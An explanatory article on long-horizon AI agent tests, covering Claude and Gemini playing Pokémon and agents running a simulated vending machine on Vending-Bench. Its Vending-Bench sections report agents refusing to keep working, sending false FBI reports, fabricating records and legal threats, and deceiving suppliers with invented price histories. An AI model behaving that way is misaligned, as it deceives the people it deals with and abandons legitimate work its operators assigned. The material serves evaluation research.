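In May 2026, Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road and won the final battles after a couple of tries. After narrowly losing to its rival, it bought healing items and revives before trying again, and used one of them in the battle it won. This response to failure was quite different from the blackout strategy of 2025. But a lost battle gives clearer feedback than a missing door, because the player knows they lost and usually has a good idea why.

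According to the retrospective, many small improvements had added up, and better vision happened to remove the last obstacle. Viewers didn't regard the win as a great leap in intelligence. Since there was only one winning run, nobody can say how much the new tools or the absence of Dig also contributed.

### Leaving too soon

One viewer noticed that Opus 4.7's willingness to change tactics had a downside. The model often abandoned a cave or building as soon as it ran into difficulty and went to do something else, whether or not that was useful.

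In Rock Tunnel, for example, Claude had difficulty and left to get Flash, the move that lights up dark caves. Human players need Flash to see where they are going, but Claude didn't because its harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. The viewer thought that Claude's trouble in the tunnel was no worse than previous models' had been, and that it should have kept going.

Claude also moved back and forth between puzzles that it could have solved one at a time. It would enter one building, leave for another, complete something elsewhere and then return, walking the whole way each time. The viewer plotted the raw data and found that Claude entered a place and finished at least one other task before leaving it for good much more often than in earlier runs. This backtracking isn't visible in a chart that shows each run as a steady climb through the game's milestones.

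Whether a stuck player should leave a puzzle or stay depends on whether what the player needs is inside it, and the player often doesn't know. Leaving got Opus 4.5 into Erika's gym and helped Opus 4.7 in Silph Co. It would also have helped 3.7 Sonnet in Cerulean City, where the way forward depended on a conversation north of the city. In Rock Tunnel and most of the boulder puzzles, everything Claude needed was already there. It makes sense to try a different tactic inside the puzzle before leaving, since that requires no walking and resets nothing, but Opus 4.7 often left first.

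### Why the step counts don't line up

Ranking these models by how many steps they needed is reasonable for the largest differences but less reliable for smaller ones. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road with 170,000 fewer steps than Opus 4.5, and changes to the harness can't plausibly explain that gap.

The main problem with comparing step counts is that Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences of button presses in a single step. It could also press the A button several times in a row during conversations and menus, which shortened every random battle it ran away from. One viewer guesses that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took fewer steps. Shorter battles also left more room in the context window for the puzzles, so the change may have improved Claude's play as well as lowering the step count.

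Longer sequences might not have made the older models faster. The developer presumably allowed longer sequences because Opus 4.7 could use them well, and a weaker model might have made more mistakes before it saw the next screenshot.

Other changes made the game harder. By the time of Opus 4.7, the developer had removed the critic, the hints about reading the graphics, and much of the general advice in the instructions. Nobody has run the older models through a full game in the newer harness, because it would take too long and cost too much.

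### Claude Fable 5 and FireRed

On June 9, 2026, a few weeks after the win in Pokémon Red, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of the same game. The harness gave it raw screenshots and no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. The announcement includes a time-lapse video of the whole playthrough.

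That removes most of the support Claude had in the runs described above. Opus 4.7 still had a navigator and labels for walkable tiles. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps or attempts, so readers can't tell how long Fable 5 was stuck, or where.

To find out how Fable 5 plays Pokémon by vision alone, the blogger qingze built a harness of about 800 lines, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The harness showed Fable 5 one screenshot at a time and the notes the model had written. The game, a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, kept running while the model thought. Every 20 turns, Fable 5 summarised what had happened and the harness discarded the old screenshots. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

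One of the instructions came from an earlier failed run with a small model. That model had written "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on the note for more than 1,800 turns, even though the live screen showed otherwise. qingze gave up on the run and added a rule that notes are past guesses and that any entry about the game being frozen should be tested again. Fable 5 therefore had a written warning about one of the mistakes that had held back its predecessors.

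The instructions also told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it did anyway. Shortly after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote a plan to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City, 141 turns before the game first mentioned the parcel. On a later route, it recognised an opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. Fable 5 used the English names in its notes, although the screen was in Chinese.

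Then qingze ran the same model, Fable 5, in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in a different region. Fable 5 knew its general goals there but remembered far fewer details. It restarted the game several times over 763 turns and never got past Route 29, one of the first roads. Its method wasn't obviously wrong, since it understood that the ledges on the road can only be crossed in one direction, looked for gaps along them, recorded what failed and changed its plan.

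qingze concludes that Fable 5 plays well where it remembers the game well, and that its vision is not what makes the difference. The parcel is strong evidence that memory helps with planning, since the name can't have come from the screen. The comparison with Crystal is weaker. It rests on one session of each game, and Crystal is an older game with a smaller, coarser picture, so vision could still account for some of the gap. Memory doesn't guarantee progress either. Earlier Claude models also knew a good deal about Pokémon Red, including the rough location of some important items, and got stuck for weeks.

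The first badge also comes before Mt. Moon and every other obstacle that stopped Claude in Pokémon Red. qingze's replication is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's description of the harness than for how Fable 5 behaves when it is stuck. Anthropic's result from Slay the Spire, a card game in which the cards and opponents change on every attempt, is more useful on that question. Keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next-strongest generally available model. Remembering a walkthrough helps less in such a game, so the gain suggests that Fable 5 also writes better notes or uses them better.

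By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was helping another AI system out of dead ends in Pokémon Red. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) reports that Jev finished the game in under a week with Opus 5's coaching. Jev picks its moves from a list of choices and is not a language model.

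## Gemini in Pokémon Blue and Crystal

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still struggling with Pokémon Red, which has the same map and story. No Claude model completed Red until a year later. Gemini's harness gave it far more help than Claude's did, particularly with seeing the game and keeping track of where it had been. Gemini still got stuck for hours at a time, often for different reasons than Claude.

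Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started the stream on March 28, 2025. Google's Gemini Team analysed his runs, including their failures, in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

### Zhang's harness

On each turn, the harness took a screenshot, laid a grid over it and sent it to Gemini along with data from the game's memory, such as the character's position and the state of the team. The data mattered much more than the screenshot. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on tests with real-world images but had trouble reading the Game Boy's pixels. When Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, the agent played about as well.

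The harness also kept a map, which hid each tile until Gemini explored it and then recorded the tile's coordinates, its type and how many times the character had visited it. One type was "cuttable", so a tree like the one Claude Opus 4.5 overlooked at Erika's gym would have appeared as text in Gemini's prompt. The map also guarded against mistakes like Claude's in the burgled house in Cerulean City, because the unexplored back half of the house would have stayed blank.

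After its win, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer suspected that having explored the cave before made things harder for Gemini, because the map no longer had unexplored areas to guide it in the right direction.

Every 100 turns, Gemini summarised what had happened, and the summary replaced the original messages. Every 1,000 turns, the harness had it compress the summaries again. Zhang writes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the stream, that the purpose was to save tokens. Gemini couldn't write notes as Claude did, though Zhang listed this as a possible addition. Instead, it kept a written list with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus plans for exploration, team composition and emergencies.

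Every 25 turns, a critic called Guidance Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions. It pointed out errors and suggested next steps in a "walkthrough" that it wrote from its own memory of the game. Zhang warned that the walkthrough could often be wrong or incomplete.

Gemini could also use two helpers, both copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with specialised instructions that the model had mostly written itself. One, the pathfinder, worked out a whole route in its reasoning and checked it against the map. It could choose its own method, such as breadth-first search, which finds every tile reachable in one move, then every tile reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the destination. Its routes ran to 50 actions and in extreme cases to 150. The other helper planned how to push boulders. Zhang added it after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road by itself and was making slow progress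 on the rest.

### The search for tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless decided several times that it needed the Tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

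The map couldn't reveal that the search was a dead-end strategy. A map with visit counts shows which rooms an agent has yet to search, but it can't show that the item doesn't exist, so the agent can always suppose it is in the next room. The thirsty guard also matched Gemini's memory of the remake.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for the spread of such an error through the agent's goals and summaries. The harness's design suggests how this happens. Once finding the Tea was a goal, Gemini read that goal again on later turns. It wrote its next summary from a context that contained the goal, and the harness then discarded the messages that showed where the idea had come from. After a few hundred turns, the false claim would appear in several places that seemed to confirm each other, and correcting one would leave the rest. The Gemini Team reports that undoing the damage could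 take a very long time.

The critic was poorly placed to correct the player because it had the same context, including the false goals, and its walkthrough drew on the same training. A model that mixes up two versions of a game as a player is likely to mix them up as a critic too. The Gemini Team names the critic, Guidance Gemini, as one source of the agent's fixations. Similarly, Claude's critic at first supported Claude's claim that it had already passed Mt. Moon.

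In another case, Gemini went into a house and came out again, hoping a guard would move. Characters in games often do move when the player leaves and returns, so the Gemini Team is a little harsh in calling such ideas obviously nonsensical. The idea was worth trying once, but a poisoned context led the model to repeat the same false statements and ignore common sense. The team also links context poisoning to Gemini's use of the blackout strategy, which Claude had also adopted.

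For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This worked at least partly, as Gemini avoided several errors that came from other Pokémon games, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. Zhang's page, which he updated during the second run, still describes the critic's walkthrough, so one copy of Gemini was apparently supplying knowledge of the game that another copy had been told to ignore.

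Memories of this kind aren't always harmful. Claude Fable 5 used one to plan ahead for Oak's Parcel. Gemini's memory of the Tea was also accurate, but for a different version of the game.

### Mazes that lead away from the goal

Gemini also got stuck when its goal was correct. *Gemini 2.5* uses the term "topological trap" for places where the goal looks close and easy to reach but the correct route requires a detour. On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase lie to the south, but the player can reach them only by a long detour over the arrow tiles. The only way through the maze on Route 13 is a narrow pass at the top. On one floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left and ignore the ladders, exits and other boulder puzzles to the south.

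Suppose a staircase is three tiles to the south, but the only route to it is twenty tiles long and starts by going north. The first move puts the agent four tiles from the stairs, and the second puts it five tiles away. An agent that judges each move by whether it gets closer to the stairs will turn back, and it has many chances to do so because it chooses again every turn. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck at a similar layout in the same basement.

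The pathfinder solved the floor in one attempt. It was a copy of the same model, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was evidently capable of the reasoning. But the pathfinder had to produce the whole route before the character moved, so it could evaluate the route by its endpoint. Breadth-first search also gives no preference to tiles near the goal, so it finds a detour as easily as a direct path of the same length.

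This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the pathfinder also had instructions specific to finding routes. The Gemini Team adds that asking for a complete solution works only if the context isn't too long. It also doesn't work for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller and faster, often failed to find even simpler paths.

### Low health and long histories

When the team's health was low, or its moves had almost run out of uses, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal the team immediately or escape from the cave. While this lasted, the model reasoned noticeably worse and sometimes failed to use the pathfinder at all. *Gemini 2.5* describes the model as simulating "panic", which happened often enough that viewers in the Twitch chat learned to recognise it.

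The Gemini Team observed that low health and poor reasoning went together but didn't measure how strongly. Some of the bad play could be due to the difficulty of having a weakened team deep in a cave. The repeated sentences about healing may also have done harm, since they stayed in the context until the next summary and could have crowded out everything else. Forgetting the pathfinder was especially harmful then, because a player with a weak team needs a short way out. Gemini instead fixated on Dig and an item called the Escape Rope, which get the player out but lose the ground already covered.

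A long history caused trouble even when the agent's Pokémon were healthy. Gemini 2.5 Pro can accept more than a million tokens, but when its context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This observation, which the Gemini Team calls anecdotal, suggests that a model can be good at finding facts in a long text but still bad at using that text to reason and plan over many steps.

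Google's test results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro also gets worse at finding particular items in a text as the text grows. On MRCR-V2, which tests this skill, it scored 58.0% with up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% with a million. But length alone doesn't determine performance, since the pathfinder often worked well with more than 100,000 tokens.

The *DeLoop* experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since summarising made loops more common there. But an agent can repeat itself either because it has lost the record of an action or because it copies an action that appears many times in a long record. Chen and colleagues conclude that better context management doesn't remove loops by itself.

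Summarising every 100 turns kept Gemini's history short. The visit counts on the map survived every summary, because the harness stored them separately.

### The trap on Cycling Road

Gemini did escape one trap that nobody had foreseen. On Cycling Road, a slope pulls the character south unless something is in the way. Two tiles on the road have obstacles on every side except the north. A player can leave them only by pressing buttons in quick succession, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses, so Gemini couldn't walk off when it landed on one.

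For four hours, Gemini tried to get out by walking, using the Escape Rope and using Dig, none of which work there. It finally escaped by using Fly, a move that carries the player to any town they have already visited. The Gemini Team considers this especially impressive because the situation can't arise when people play the game normally, so the solution can't have come from the training data. The model would have known what Fly does, but using it to get out of a trap was new, since players normally use it just to travel.

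Several things made this easier than the search for the Tea. Gemini was right that its problem was being unable to leave the tile. It also had a limited number of moves and items to try, and each one failed almost at once, whereas the search for the Tea could always continue in another building. Gemini was also lucky that one of its Pokémon already knew Fly, because the run could have ended there otherwise.

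Gemini also recovered well from a lost battle. In a run that started with the fire-type Pokémon Charmander, Gemini lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses water types. It then spent over 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against water types. They gained around 25 levels between them, and Gemini won the rematch.

### From 813 hours to 406

The first run took 813 hours. The second, which began on May 22, 2025, took 406.5 hours, even though Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon it had skipped in the first run, with boulder puzzles across five floors. In the Safari Zone, Gemini got both abilities it needed in 5 attempts, compared with 17 in the first run.

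Zhang built much of the harness during the first run, changing it as difficulties came up, so Gemini spent some of the 813 hours on problems that he later fixed. In the second run, Gemini had the finished harness from the start, including the boulder helper. It was also told to play as a newcomer, and the run used a more recent version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only one run under each set of conditions, nobody can say how much each change contributed or how much was luck.

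Viewers accused Zhang of cheating by stepping in during the first run. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he replies that he occasionally made changes to improve Gemini's general reasoning but never gave it directions for particular areas. He admits one exception, when he told Gemini that it had to talk to a member of the criminal gang twice to get the key to the Hideout's elevator.

For the second run, Zhang planned to intervene only if a limitation of the system made progress impossible, and he warned that confirming this might take weeks. He would then improve the harness and restart the game. This made the second run a better test of whether Gemini could get out of traps by itself, because it had to do so without changes to the harness.

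### The race in Pokémon Crystal

Zhang kept refining the harness as Gemini moved on to other games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini was the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue, Yellow Legacy on hard mode, and Pokémon Crystal without losing a battle. The paper attributes this to a person repeatedly improving the harness.

In late 2025, Zhang had two models play Crystal at the same time in this harness, and he wrote about the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Crystal is longer than Blue, with sixteen badges in two regions and a hidden final boss called Red.

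Gemini 3 Pro won every badge and beat Red in 17 days without losing a battle, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four badges. Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens, while 2.5 Pro was projected to need 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to finish. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished the game in 24,178 turns and 2.5 Pro in about 42,108. This is hard to reconcile with the projection, which implies that 2.5 Pro had not finished.

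The size of the gap is uncertain because the projection assumes that 2.5 Pro would have continued at a similar pace, and agents in these games often stand still for a long time and then advance quickly once they get past an obstacle. Gemini 3 Pro was also down for long periods because Google's service was overloaded, so 17 days understates its speed. In the discussion thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, started by alphabetting, one reader objected that a single run of each model is not strong evidence. Another wondered whether Gemini 3 Pro had trained on articles about the places where 2.5 Pro got stuck. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's lead of sixteen badges to four is large.

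Gemini 2.5 Pro went in loops at the Olivine Lighthouse, among other places, according to 80aj's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025). The player has to climb this tower to find a gym leader, and the route drops back to a lower floor partway up. This fits the pattern of a topological trap, which may explain the loops. One reader in the thread, who had recently played the game, was surprised because they had found the lighthouse obvious. 2.5 Pro also lost time by training its Pokémon more than it needed to.

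The same reader was less surprised by the difficulty in the Goldenrod Underground, where the player has to set switches that open and close shutters. The reader had solved this puzzle by trial and error without ever understanding it. The puzzle comes after the seventh badge, so Gemini 3 Pro was presumably the model that had difficulty with it.

To prevent another search for the Tea, Zhang had again told the models to rely on what they observed and not on their training. When he asked the model about the shutters in a separate chat, it gave the correct solution most of the time. He concluded that the instruction had suppressed the model's knowledge, so Gemini had to work out an answer it already had. Some readers thought it was only acting as if it lacked the knowledge, and one suggested changing the solution in the game's code to see whether the model could still find it.

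Gemini 3 Pro also got stuck in loops. It wasted hours because it assumed that the in-game radio was controlled with left and right rather than up and down. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the model often acted on hypotheses without testing them first. It also tended to overlook what characters in the game could have told it about a puzzle.

It was better at working around the harness's restrictions. When one kept it from entering the long button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, it wrote a tool that could send them. By then the harness let models create their own tools, which Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do in the Blue runs.

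In Pokémon Crystal's eighth gym, the player has to push boulders through holes in the floor. The text data from the game's memory didn't show which boulders had fallen, and Gemini 3 Pro was stuck in a long loop until it checked the screenshot. In Pokémon Blue, by contrast, removing the images had made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

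## Vending-Bench: agents running a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measures long-term coherence, the ability to keep performing well over a long period. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, chose the job of running a vending machine because each part of it is easy. By contrast, an agent that stops making progress in Pokémon may be facing a hard puzzle or may be unable to make out the screen. In the simulation, an agent orders snacks and drinks by email, has them put in the machine and sets the prices. Some runs made a good profit over months of simulated time. Others failed within weeks, often because a delivery came later in the day than the agent expected.

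### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It can send and read email, search the web, and check its balance and storage room inventory. It can't handle the machine directly, so it instructs a sub-agent that stands in for a person on site. The sub-agent can move goods from storage into the machine, collect the cash, change prices and count the remaining stock.

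To buy stock, the agent searches for wholesalers and emails them. The language model GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies. An order has to include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent receives an email saying they are in storage.

GPT-4o also sets a reference price for each product, the expected sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. For example, a soda with a reference price of $2, expected sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5 would lose 1.5% of its sales for every 1% added to the price. At $2.40, 20% above the reference price, the machine would sell 7 a day. The simulation then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

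Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. If the agent replies without calling a tool, the harness sends a fixed reminder to continue its mission by using its tools.

The harness shows the model the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and drops everything older. Unlike the Pokémon harnesses, it doesn't write summaries. The agent can keep notes in a scratchpad and two simple databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and most runs used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours.

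The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at the price it paid for them. An agent with $300 in its account, $40 in the machine and 100 cans that cost $1 each would score $440. Buying stock therefore doesn't lower the score. An agent that did nothing for 100 days would finish with $300.

### Results by model

Backlund and Petersson compared nine models with one person, who did the job for five hours through a chat window and knew only what was in the instructions. The last two columns show the average day sales stopped for good and the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up.

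| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | n/a |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
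| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than two and a half times as much as the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had at least one run that finished below the $500 it started with. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are identical, which suggests that its row describes only one run.

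Results varied sharply between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well once and failed within a few days in the other four runs. GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in two runs out of five. Sonnet did so in three and o3-mini in four, so Sonnet was not the more reliable of the two despite its much higher average.

The human player was still selling when the session ended, and thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task. This is one player's opinion of their own reliability, but it is plausible given how the models failed.

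In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and sales rate, and it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed. It also made minor mistakes. It ordered new goods when it could have restocked from storage, and it wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad that it never reread.

Other runs declined through inactivity. All the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini spent long stretches waiting for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers, while the fee reduced its net worth. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee for GPT-4o mini, the model sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting.

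### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. In it, Sonnet wrongly concluded that goods it had ordered had already arrived. Backlund and Petersson found the same mistake in most of the failures they examined. The supplier's confirmation gives an expected delivery date, and the agent assumes that the goods are in storage that morning, although they may not arrive until later in the day.

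This was a reasonable first guess. The agent then told the sub-agent to fill the machine, which was also reasonable, but the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to put in it.

That error was evidence against Sonnet's belief, which Sonnet could have tested by checking what was in storage. A person would probably have looked again in the afternoon or waited for the delivery email. Sonnet instead decided that the system had failed. This is the first step that doesn't follow sensibly from the earlier ones, and everything afterward depends on it.

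Sonnet had also misread the rules, treating ten days without a sale as the condition for failure when it was actually ten days without paying the fee. By its own later count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. But asking urgently for help made sense given that Sonnet had concluded its equipment was broken and its deadline was close. At message 190, it searched the web for emergency contacts, and three messages later it wrote to an "Executive Team" warning that the business was about to collapse.

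Sonnet was trying to reach a support team that didn't exist, so it couldn't get help. It then cited the lack of a response as a reason to escalate. A person with a real employer might also do this for a day or two.

At message 245, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. This would have been a poor decision even if both of its false beliefs had been true, because closing guaranteed the failure it was trying to avoid. Sonnet also had no tool for closing the business. It had only sent an email saying that the business was closed, and from then on it treated the closure as a fact.

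The simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet believed it had shut the business down, and if it had, it would have been right to object to the charge, so its email about unauthorised fees at message 311 was consistent with that belief. At message 359, it escalated by reporting an automated theft to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. This didn't follow from its belief, because the amount was tiny and Sonnet had known about the fee from the start, since the rule it had misread was about paying it.

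By message 391, Sonnet was refusing to work. It wrote that the business was dead and that it had surrendered all its assets to the FBI. The harness kept sending its usual reminder to continue, which Sonnet treated as an attempt to interfere with a crime scene. It made up an entry in a federal crime database that listed $24 as stolen. At message 430, it wrote that the laws of physics made it impossible for the business to exist. These replies would not make sense even if Sonnet's earlier false beliefs had been true. The reminders continued until message 1,076, when Sonnet's reply was blank.

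Much of this resembles the context poisoning in Gemini's Pokémon runs, because Sonnet came to treat its own statements as evidence. Its facts first came from the supplier and the sub-agent, but by the time it wrote to the FBI, the closure, the crime and the emergency had all come from its own emails.

The episode cost Sonnet very little money. Its lowest net worth in any run was $476, the same amount as in its tally of the theft, so the FBI run was probably its worst by score. No other model's worst run scored higher, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash's scored the same. An agent that refuses to do anything also stops spending, so the worst-run scores are a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved.

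### Other collapses, and a recovery

The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery. The agent tried for a while to find someone who could resolve the problem. Then, at message 758, it wrote that it would use the appropriate tool to move on to the next day, but it didn't call the tool. The harness reminded it to use its tools, and it wrote nearly the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

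Unlike Sonnet, o3-mini had a good next step and stated it in every reply. It was in a loop in the strictest sense, producing nearly identical replies. The accumulating replies may have made another more likely, as seemed to happen when Gemini copied actions from a long history.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake about a delivery. It checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. It demanded $30,926.50, made up of $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. Later it put the damages at $54,520.50.

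Haiku's first letter would have been sensible if it had really paid and received nothing. Repeating it daily with a shorter deadline each time was unreasonable, particularly because Haiku could have checked the storage room at any time and found the products it was suing over, available to sell.

In Sonnet's second-shortest run, which contained no threats, sales were poor because Sonnet hadn't understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. It looked up the permits it would need for a new spot, tried to get a tax number for the business and arranged meetings with vendors about other sites. These are normal steps for a business planning a move, but the strategy was a dead end because moving the machine wouldn't get it stocked.

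These failures look very different, but Backlund and Petersson point out that most of them were easy to recover from. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245, it declared that its business had failed and it could not continue. More than 700 messages later, it was replying to the reminders with pleas for something to do and questions about its own existence. It then began writing a story about an agent staring into a digital void. The agent in the story checked its inbox. At message 1,081, Gemini focused in the story on the date of an email it had seen before. The supplier had sent that email after Gemini tried to stock the machine.

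Sonnet and o3-mini had lacked this information. If the email came after the attempt, the attempt had failed because it was too early, and trying again would now work. Gemini told the sub-agent to restock and made some sales.

It is hard to draw a lesson about persistence from this recovery, because Gemini had received the same automatic reminder hundreds of times, and so had the agents that never recovered. Writing a story may have helped by breaking the pattern of refusals, or the recovery may have been chance. It does show that the model could work out what had happened from information it already had.

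### Did the agents run out of memory?

The obvious explanation for an agent's collapse after weeks of work is that its memory overflowed. This can mean that the model handles long text badly, or that it lost information when the harness dropped older text. Backlund and Petersson mainly tested the first possibility.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't fully explain why the models stop selling. The input grows only until the memory is full at 30,000 tokens, so if its growth were the problem, sales should stop before then. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and o3-mini for 34, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. All of these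 models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111, apparently in a single run. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81.

The higher figure doesn't show that memory caused the collapses either. An agent that does little each day will get through more simulated days before its memory fills up, and also before anything else goes wrong. Both dates would then be later even if they were unrelated. Nine averages, most of them taken over five very different runs, aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

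The gaps for single models are more informative. Haiku's gap suggests that an agent can fail before its memory is full. Sonnet's gap makes it unlikely that growing text caused the failure, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. If the harness drops a supplier's account number on day 51 and the agent doesn't need it until day 90, the problem appears long after the memory filled.

In a second test, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, and even those with 10,000 tokens deteriorated over time. The amount of memory made no significant difference to how often they used their notes.

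Each setting had five runs, and only two of the standard runs made a gain, so one more success or failure could have changed how the settings ranked. The result is some evidence that doubling the memory wouldn't have prevented this model's failures, but it is too weak to show that extra memory does harm. It also may not apply to stronger models. In Anthropic's later tests on BrowseComp, more room for summaries helped Opus 4.6 a great deal but didn't help Sonnet 4.5.

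The best argument against the memory explanation is that, in the collapses, the agents that wrongly thought a delivery had come remembered its date but misunderstood what it meant. Memory could still have affected what happened afterwards, for instance if the sub-agent's first error message dropped out of the context window while the agent's alarmed emails stayed in.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the first version in November 2025. It draws on the company's experience with physical machines, such as the one in Anthropic's office shop. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods, and agents have to negotiate lower prices even with the honest ones. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

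Late deliveries, which set off many of the early collapses, are now a deliberate part of the test. But the agent also has clearer instructions: the company that owns the machine will give it no help or support, and orders appear in storage automatically when they arrive. An agent that understands this has less reason to look for executives.

The starting balance and the fee are the same, but a run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance and excludes unsold stock, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

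In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

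Early collapses seem to have disappeared among the leading models. Andon Labs publishes a range with each average, and the range for GPT-6 Astra is plus or minus $1,074. If one of five Astra runs had broken down in the first weeks and finished with $500, the other four would have needed about $19,300 each to produce the published average. The range would then have been several thousand dollars, whether it measures the spread of the runs or the uncertainty of the average. The same calculation rules out such a run for every model in September's top ten.

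It doesn't rule out shorter episodes that an agent recovered from. Complete failure was still possible in 2026. Grok 4.3, further down the table, averaged $35, less than a tenth of what it started with. A score that low could come from a collapse, a year of bad deals or both.

Andon Labs says the best models tend to share two traits. They use their tools at a steady rate through the whole year, without the decline that affected every model in 2025, and they get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The first trait is close to what the original test was designed to measure. Once several models have it, the differences between them depend more on how well they trade.

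Dishonest profit-seeking has also become a concern. Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceiving their suppliers, and in one case Opus 5.5 used a price history it had invented.

An agent can do poorly over a year without collapsing, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. It came 12th in November with $9,628, less than 60% of what Gemini 4 Carbon made. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5.2 placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods, and its memory was inadequate for the task.

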